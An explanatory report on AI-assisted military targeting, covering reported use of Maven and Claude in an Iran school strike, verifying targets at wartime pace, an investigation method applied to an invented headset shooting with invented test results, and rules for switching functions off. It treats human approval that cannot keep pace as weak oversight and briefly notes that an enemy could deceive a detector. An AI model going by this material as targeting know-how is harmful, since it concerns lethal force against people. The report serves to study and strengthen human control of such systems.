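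It is unconfirmed whether AI selected the school. The Independent's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI* cites reports that the Maven Smart System, made by the US software company Palantir, helped prioritise targets in the campaign and used Anthropic's AI model Claude. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). Both companies have an interest in the answer, and neither statement rules out a contribution from AI.

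The Pentagon's findings on the Iran school strike could settle much of this. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

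If the reports about old intelligence are right, the error could have happened without AI. An analyst can correctly record a building as military, but the record becomes wrong if the building later becomes a school. Faster software can then show a commander the old record sooner, leaving less time for anyone to check its date. A headset could repeat the error by using an old database entry to outline a building in red. The outline should therefore show both when someone last confirmed what the building was and when the network last sent the entry.

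### Checking targets at speed

Newsweek reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If each target needed the 18-minute check from the earlier time budget, checking 1,000 would take 300 hours, or 13 teams working all day without a break. Planners may have checked many of the targets before the war, so the pace alone doesn't prove they were careless. But an army that wants this pace has to provide enough people to check the targets. Senator Mark Kelly told Cooper that, as he understood it, Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one.

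On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing appears to be the one announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, with witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and three other institutions. Human Rights Watch had already backed a requirement to keep the speed and scale of military AI within users' cognitive capacities in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (June 2026).

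The witnesses' concern is compatible with Cooper's assurance, because an officer can approve every strike without having time to notice a bad one. A headquarters could test for this by planting wrong targets in exercises, including some based on old records. If its officers approve 18 of 20 wrong targets at wartime pace, their approval provides very little protection.

A House bill introduced in July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That would help when the software misreads an image, but it might not when a building has changed use, because a ten-year-old human report is also a non-AI source. The check needs a recent source that is independent of the record used to produce the target.

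### Investigating a wrong flag

An investigation depends on records that someone decided to keep beforehand. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the US defence department said it could not determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. After a shooting that involved a flag, investigators could work through these steps:

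1. **Preserve the evidence.** Secure the squad's headsets, network logs, settings and software versions before anyone installs an update.
2. **Reconstruct what the soldier saw.** Replay the view through his lens second by second, with the marks at their actual size and brightness. Keep clearer drone footage separate.
3. **List what the display hid.** Look for people covered by labels, items ranked too low to appear, undelivered corrections and positions without an age.
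4. **Establish whether he could contest the flag.** Check whether he had time, evidence and a working control, and whether a correction would have reached the others.
5. **Test possible causes separately.** Change one thing at a time in the replay and see whether the outcome would probably have changed.

The table applies the last step to the invented village shooting, with invented test results.

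| Possible fault | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Replay the event with every message arriving on time | The flag appears as "disputed", because a teammate had already rejected it |
| Threshold | Run the detector on the whole patrol at a threshold of 0.60 instead of 0.50 | It no longer flags the man, but it also misses two more armed people |
| Symbol | Show the scene to two groups of 20 soldiers, with different marks | 14 report an armed man when they see the label; 6 do when they see an arrow and an enlarged image |
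| Training | Check which errors the soldier had practised with | He had never met a wrong flag or a lost connection |
| Orders | Compare the written order with what the squad understood | The order barred firing on a flag alone, but half the squad thought self-defence was an exception |

The soldiers who view the replay should come from another unit and not know how the event ended, to guard against the hindsight that Hawley saw in the Patriot inquiry. If 14 of 20 make the same mistake, the true share of soldiers who would make it could plausibly be from 46% to 88%, but it is clearly not a mistake that only one careless soldier would make. The result doesn't excuse the shot, because reporting an armed man is different from shooting him.

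Investigators should also keep looking after they find one change that would have saved the man. Here, delivering the correction, changing the symbol or explaining the order might each have saved him. Raising the threshold might have too, but it would also have meant missing two more gunmen, so that change needs testing on many patrols before anyone adopts it. The unit can fix the order that afternoon, while the manufacturer may need months to fix the lost connection.

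### When to switch a function off

A unit should decide before deployment what would make it switch a function off, because a squad that has grown used to the display may keep explaining its errors away. These are reasonable warning signs:

- A soldier aims at or fires on an unarmed person because of a flag.
- Flags are right much less often than the approved tests predicted.
- Rejected flags return without new evidence, or corrections fail to reach other soldiers.
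- Marks appear on the wrong people, or old positions look current.
- Soldiers start accepting most planted errors or finding fewer unmarked threats.
- The software, sensors or surroundings have changed, and nobody has repeated the tests.
- The same object or place keeps triggering false flags, which could mean that an enemy is deceiving the detector.

One serious event is enough for the first sign, but falling accuracy needs a numerical rule. Suppose tests showed that 49% of flags should be right. The unit checks flags in batches of 20 and switches the function off if four or fewer in a batch are right. If the detector is still working as tested, this would happen by chance in fewer than 1% of batches. If the share of right flags has fallen to 16%, the first batch would trigger the rule 79% of the time. The unit has to choose the flags at random, since soldiers will find it easiest to check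 people nearby, where the detector is probably most accurate.

Any squad leader should be able to switch a function off immediately. Switching it back on should require a repeat test and approval from someone outside the squad, who is under less pressure to restore it.

The unit should switch off only what the fault affects. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that getting permission often took too long to stop a ballistic missile, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, no more missiles came. If a headset's person labels fail, its drone alerts and friendly positions should stay on unless the same fault affects them, as an error in head tracking would.

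While person flagging is off, the lens should display "person flags off" so that nobody takes the lack of outlines as an all-clear.
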